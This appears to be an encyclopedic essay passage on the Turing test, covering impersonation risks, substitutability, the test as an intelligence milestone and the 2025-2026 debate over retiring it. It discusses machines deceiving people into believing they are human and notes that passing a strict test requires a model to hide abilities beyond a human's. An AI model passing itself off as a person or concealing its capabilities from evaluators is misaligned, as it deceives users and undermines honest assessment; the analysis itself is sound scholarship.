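Turing replied that doubts about a machine's consciousness apply equally to other people. Nobody can observe another person's feelings, and people usually adopt the polite convention that everyone thinks. But people have evidence about each other besides conversation, because they have similar bodies and brains and a common ancestry. A machine that passes a typed test has none of these.

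### Impersonation and substitution

The test is useful whatever it shows about minds, because it directly measures whether a machine can make someone believe it is a person. Jones and Bergen think this matters because the worst harms from language models are likely to come when people don't realise they are dealing with one. They take up Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" and his comparison with money. Imitation conversations might reduce the value of real ones, as forged notes reduce the value of real money.

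A loose test is the better guide to how often ordinary people would be deceived, because most victims are not trained judges. A strict test would show whether anyone could detect the deception from the conversation alone. If a machine met the strict condition, a bank or dating site could not reliably tell from a typed chat whether a customer was a person, even with software or expert help. It would need other evidence, such as an identity document or a meeting. This practical consequence would follow even if the machine had no mind.

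Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, or whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. They infer that models could take over parts of jobs that involve short conversations. But an employer seldom needs a replacement to go unnoticed. A program can sort out a refund even if the customer knows it is a program, and one that imitated a tired clerk perfectly would also make the clerk's mistakes. Indistinguishability matters more where people want the relationship itself, as in friendship or romance.

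### A milestone for general ability

Rahimov and colleagues defend the test as a possible measure of general intelligence. They propose long sessions with expert judges and expert human witnesses, speech and video, and practical tasks such as building a website or placing an order online. They argue that if a machine remained indistinguishable from people throughout, that would be strong evidence of human-level intelligence, at least for anything done on a computer. Jones and Bergen see a related advantage over ordinary benchmarks. A model may have memorised the answers to a benchmark's fixed questions, but a judge can make up a new question or follow up a weak answer.

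A model would have to hide any abilities that exceed a human's to pass a strict test. Hayes and Ford foresaw that a program built from AI techniques would be "both far too good and far too bad" to pass. A strict test penalises both faults, so a more capable model could score lower. A machine that passed would have shown every human ability that the judges tested, but also a skill at hiding its strengths that has little to do with general ability.

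An experimenter could separate the two faults by recording what gave the machine away. The failure would be evidence of a missing ability if the judges found questions that people could answer and the machine could not, but not if they relied only on its speed and knowledge.

Rahimov and colleagues suggest, for different reasons, letting both the machine and the human witness use the internet and other AI systems, which would also reduce the problem. A person with those tools can answer in any language and do any sum, so the machine would no longer have to hide these skills. But the person could also copy out a chatbot's replies, leaving the judge to compare two machines. To discourage this, the organisers would have to pay human witnesses for being recognised as human, as Rahimov and colleagues did in their own experiment.

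### The debate over retiring the test

The 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, in 2025, prompted calls to drop the test. Communications of the ACM's *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* reports that at a Royal Society meeting in London, the computer scientist Wendy Hall praised the paper for lasting so long but said Turing had overestimated human intelligence. The article argues that people are so easily persuaded a system is intelligent that the test has lost its meaning. Ball's *Was the Turing test always meaningless* reports that almost all the expert speakers at the meeting rejected the popular idea that a pass marks a significant threshold. A conference at King's College, Cambridge, also found the test outdated and limiting, though the organisers' account, King's E-Lab's *Imitation and Intelligence* (2025), leaves open what should replace it.

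Others thought the critics were discarding too much. SelfAwarePatterns' *Why I still think Turing's insight matters* (2025), a reply to an article in *Nature*, argues that Turing's achievement was to replace a vague question with one that people could investigate. Rahimov and colleagues want to make the test harder instead of abandoning it. French had already taken the opposite view in *Moving Beyond the Turing Test* (2012), which recommended accepting computers as sophisticated sources of information that people can talk to, without asking them to pass for human.

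The argument that judges are gullible is convincing against loose tests. ELIZA passed as human in more than a fifth of its five-minute games, so a few minutes with lay judges cannot establish that a machine is intelligent. The argument is much weaker against a strict test, whose judges are the hardest to fool. The case against a strict test has to rest on French's point that resemblance to people is the wrong thing to measure, which applies if the test is meant to track general ability.

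Calls for a replacement continued in 2026. The Skeptic's *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose*, published in September, calls for a new benchmark for machine intelligence and notes that some versions weaken Turing's design by having the judge question only one witness. In July, the Taiwanese news site TechNews reported on *Turing's Mistake*, a book by the computer scientist Peter Denning, who argues that AI research has long rested on a mistaken assumption in Turing's 1950 paper. According to the article's headline, he believes AI will never master people's tacit knowledge.

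Kapor made a similar claim when he bet against Kurzweil in 2002. If machines can't acquire tacit knowledge and that knowledge shows in what people type, a determined judge should always be able to find questions that expose a machine. A strict test could prove that prediction wrong, so a critic who wants to retire the test but keep the claim would need another way to test it.
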